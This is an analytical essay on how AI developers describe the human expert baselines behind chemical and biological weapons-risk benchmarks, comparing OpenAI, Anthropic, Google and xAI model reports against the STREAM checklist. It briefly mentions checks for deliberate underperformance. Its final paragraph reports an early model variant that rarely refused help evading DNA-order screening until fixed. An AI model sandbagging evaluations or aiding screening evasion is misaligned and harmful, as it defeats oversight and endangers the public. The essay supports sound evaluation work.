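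In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Luca Righetti, whose reporting checklist grew into STREAM, argued that a test can rule out that a model could help novices only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help and the model clearly fails it. Readers need to know how experts scored to tell whether a model failed, but OpenAI gave no expert score for its tacit knowledge test or for ProtocolQA, even though ProtocolQA's creators had already published one.

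| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 74.5% (near-final version), 81% (final version) | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge | 69.1% (near-final version) | No score at the time; OpenAI later gave 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialized DNA software |

On ProtocolQA, the final version of o1-preview did about as well as the experts, so it did not clearly fail. The tacit knowledge result is harder to interpret. If the questions stayed the same, o1-preview scored above the 80th percentile of the experts OpenAI later tested but below their consensus.

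Cloning Scenarios, which tests planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA, was the only one of the three tests on which the model clearly did worse than the experts. It scored about halfway between guessing (20%) and the experts. FutureHouse, which created the test, thought the experts could have done better with more effort, which would widen the gap. The experts also had software that o1-preview lacked, which might narrow it, although the US AI Safety Institute gave the model similar tools and saw no clear effect. Righetti considered this test the least relevant of the three because it was designed for professional research and has little to do with troubleshooting lab work.

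The model and the experts may not have answered the same cloning questions. The model scored 39.4%, but no whole number of right answers on the 41-question test gives that percentage; 16 would be 39.0%. Thirteen out of 33 would be 39.4%, so OpenAI may have used a smaller set, or the figure may be an average over several runs. Righetti noticed that four of the five models in OpenAI's results had exactly this score and wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong.

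This showed that OpenAI's tests gave little support to its claim that o1-preview couldn't help a novice make a weapon, though it didn't prove that the model could. Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough for an outsider to find the problem, which most companies did not do. Righetti also disclosed that Open Philanthropy, then Righetti's employer, had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

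In August 2025, xAI compared Grok 4 with a human score of about 38% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols. xAI called the people who got this score "human experts" without saying that they were graduate students. The benchmark's creator explained in the discussion under the essay that graduate students had served as the experts because money was short. Some graduate students are very good at troubleshooting, but a reader who knew who they were would be less impressed that Grok 4 beat them by 6 to 9 points.

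### Three reports compared with STREAM

Reed and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in October 2025. They checked every chemistry and biology benchmark in three model reports from that spring against STREAM. The reports, chosen from the most detailed available, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For most benchmarks, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion and noted the passages that supported their view. Righetti and the other two researchers then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They sent their judgments and reasons to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the ratings. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

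| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Four parts of LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 (its highest count) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test; test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 (its highest count) |
| Best practice from all three | Any | 16 of 23 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. The counts also include partly met criteria, which score half a point under STREAM, so 11 of 20 could mean a score from 5.5 to 11 points.

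The last row supports Reed and colleagues' view that developers could improve by copying one another. On the virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals for its model's score but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no such intervals. Readers need both to judge whether a model beats the experts.

Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader would have seen a model somewhat better than the last one. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for all six tests in the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test, but with the expert scores added, the chart as a whole shows a model at or above expert level on written biology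 and chemistry tests.

Google could have included these scores without testing anyone. Reed and colleagues took them from three papers, the last published in April 2025, two months before Google's report. Readers would then have known that Google could no longer use low benchmark scores as evidence of safety.

Seven of the criteria went unmet in all three reports. One of these is that developers state what results would have changed their conclusion. Readers can't tell this from a human score alone, because a company might become concerned when the model matches the experts' average, or only when it beats every expert. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for this purpose, and Reed and colleagues encouraged it to publish more about them.

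### OpenAI's human baselines in September 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives an indicative threshold for each of the four biology tests OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has reached High. All four thresholds come from human scores. The table shows what the card's biology chapter discloses about the people who produced those scores.

| | Virology test | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench |
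|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 36 | 19 | Not stated | 12 |
| Qualifications | "Virology experts" | PhD, over one year of wet-lab experience | "Expert" | PhD, "independent" |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
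| Uncertainty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Source of the human score | SecureBio's paper | OpenAI's own baseline | Not stated | OpenAI's own baseline |

This is a clear improvement on the o1-preview card. OpenAI now gives a human score for every test in this group, the number of people for three of them, and the score that would concern it. It has improved less on reporting the conditions people worked under. Readers still can't tell how much time the 12 scientists who took TroubleshootingBench had, or whether they could look anything up.

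The blanks in the virology column matter least, because OpenAI took that baseline from SecureBio, and readers can look up the conditions in SecureBio's publications. OpenAI may be the only source for the baselines it ran itself, which makes them harder to check.

OpenAI also doesn't explain its choice of human statistic. Its threshold is the 80th percentile on three tests and the experts' consensus on the fourth. McCaslin and colleagues want a brief justification when a developer doesn't use the average or the same statistic it uses for the model. OpenAI might have chosen the 80th percentile to compare the model with a strong specialist, or because an average seemed too easy to beat, and a reader would interpret a near miss differently in each case.

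The missing details probably would not have changed OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High. After OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the model was above the threshold on three of the four tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, where a different time limit for the 19 scientists could have raised or lowered the threshold without affecting the other three results. The missing details would matter much more in a report that used these baselines to argue that a model was safe.

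OpenAI may soon have fewer human baselines to report. It thinks models may have reached about the highest scores that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench can measure, and is considering retiring both. TroubleshootingBench was still in use at the end of October, when OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covered it alongside ProtocolQA and the virology test.

### Thresholds set by surveys of experts

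OpenAI uses different tests to judge whether a model has reached Critical, the level that concerns novel threats. These tests have no human scores. In one, the model sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest. The score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, averaged over three sets of measurements. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40.

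There is a good case for leaving people out of this comparison, because hardly anyone could predict the effects of some 200 mutations by eye. The human score would be low, and almost any model would beat it. Software is a more useful baseline for such tasks. On another of these tests, about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, OpenAI reports 0.288 for a simple method based on a freely available protein model, 0.528 for Astra and 0.600 for its threshold. With that baseline, readers can see that Astra does much better than the free tool.

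However, one part of the Critical threshold concerns help to experts, who would use software too. A fairer human baseline would be a computational biologist with the usual programs and several days to work. It would be expensive, but it would show whether the model can do something a well-equipped specialist can't, which is closer to what OpenAI needs to know.

McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer that uses expert opinion instead of a human baseline should describe how it collected those opinions. OpenAI gives the number of experts and says that setting these thresholds is difficult, but it does not give the experts' fields, the question they answered or how much they disagreed. If the median answer were 0.60 but 4 of the 14 experts thought that 0.40 would already be worrying, Astra would be below the threshold and still worry more than a quarter of the experts.

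A human baseline would be easier to obtain for Bio-Probe, a newer, exploratory test in the GPT-6.2 card. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis. Other biologists could make the same 21 predictions in an afternoon. With so few results, a small difference between their scores and the model's would mean little, but the comparison would at least show whether the model predicted better than they did.

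### Comparing developers in late 2026

In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the evidence for these models and found that the companies often test different things. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Human scores are more useful as a result. A reader who can't compare two models directly may still be able to compare each with people who took the same version of the test, but only if each company describes that version and those people.

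Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test when it assesses its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it added a note crediting the Center for AI Safety's contribution to that evaluation. A dated change log is good practice for human baselines as well, because readers who have copied a score might otherwise not learn that it was corrected.

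For the upper threshold, Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2 relied on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that the teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools that the model did not necessarily cause. STREAM asks for this kind of information about human baselines, and it is just as useful here. If the software hindered the teams, their weak results may understate what experts could do with the same model and better tools.

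Google's safety reports now cover more than benchmark scores. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about ten pages on CBRN risks, with separate parts on threat modeling, threshold assessments, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed. But length is a poor guide to how well a company describes its baselines. A ten-page chapter can still omit a baseline's time limit, and OpenAI could supply most of the details missing from its four baselines in a short paragraph.

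Smaller companies sometimes disclose less than OpenAI does, as Reflection AI did in its report on Beam. Some of the fullest accounts of human baselines come from outside evaluators. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains why the PhD biologists' scores on ABC-Bench varied so much. The biologists probably differed in motivation, biological skill and coding ability, and every task involved programming in Python. SecureBio adds that it is hard to simulate the conditions of a motivated attacker. The average score is therefore not a reliable measure of how well biologists understand biology, since a good biologist who writes poor code could score badly, and a model that beats that person may only be better at programming.

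Outside evaluators usually have too little time before a release to recruit new experts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Eighteen days is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to recruit 36 virologists. Evaluators therefore have to rely on existing human scores, and any gaps in how researchers documented those scores carry over into each new assessment.

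### What audits of public reports can miss

Reed and colleagues looked at three reports from companies that were among the most open. They left out some other developers that had published no report on their main model, or too little about biology and chemistry to compare. Their results therefore probably make the industry of spring 2025 look more transparent than it was. They also warn that the findings may not describe current practice. For example, OpenAI switched to SecureBio's recommended virology format after the report they examined.

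Grading also involves judgment, even with a detailed rubric. STREAM's half point for describing baseliners depends partly on stating their field, and OpenAI says only that its ProtocolQA group had PhDs and wet-lab experience. A lenient grader would accept laboratory biology as a field, but a strict one would not. OpenAI would earn another half point for the human score and nothing for the unstated conditions, so two audits of the same report could give this baseline either 0.5 or 1 out of 3.

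Counting criteria also hides how much each gap matters. STREAM gives equal weight to the experts' time limit, which could determine whether a model scores above or below them, and the number of days a company spent interpreting its results, which rarely would. An audit of human baselines would be more useful if it focused on a detailed check of the comparisons that affected a safety decision.

Finally, developers may share unpublished details with governments and outside evaluators. Reed and colleagues note that several companies already give such information to national AI safety institutes. Some people outside OpenAI may therefore know the time limit that its card omits.

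Private review can lead a developer to fix problems that a virologist could not discover from the public card. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.
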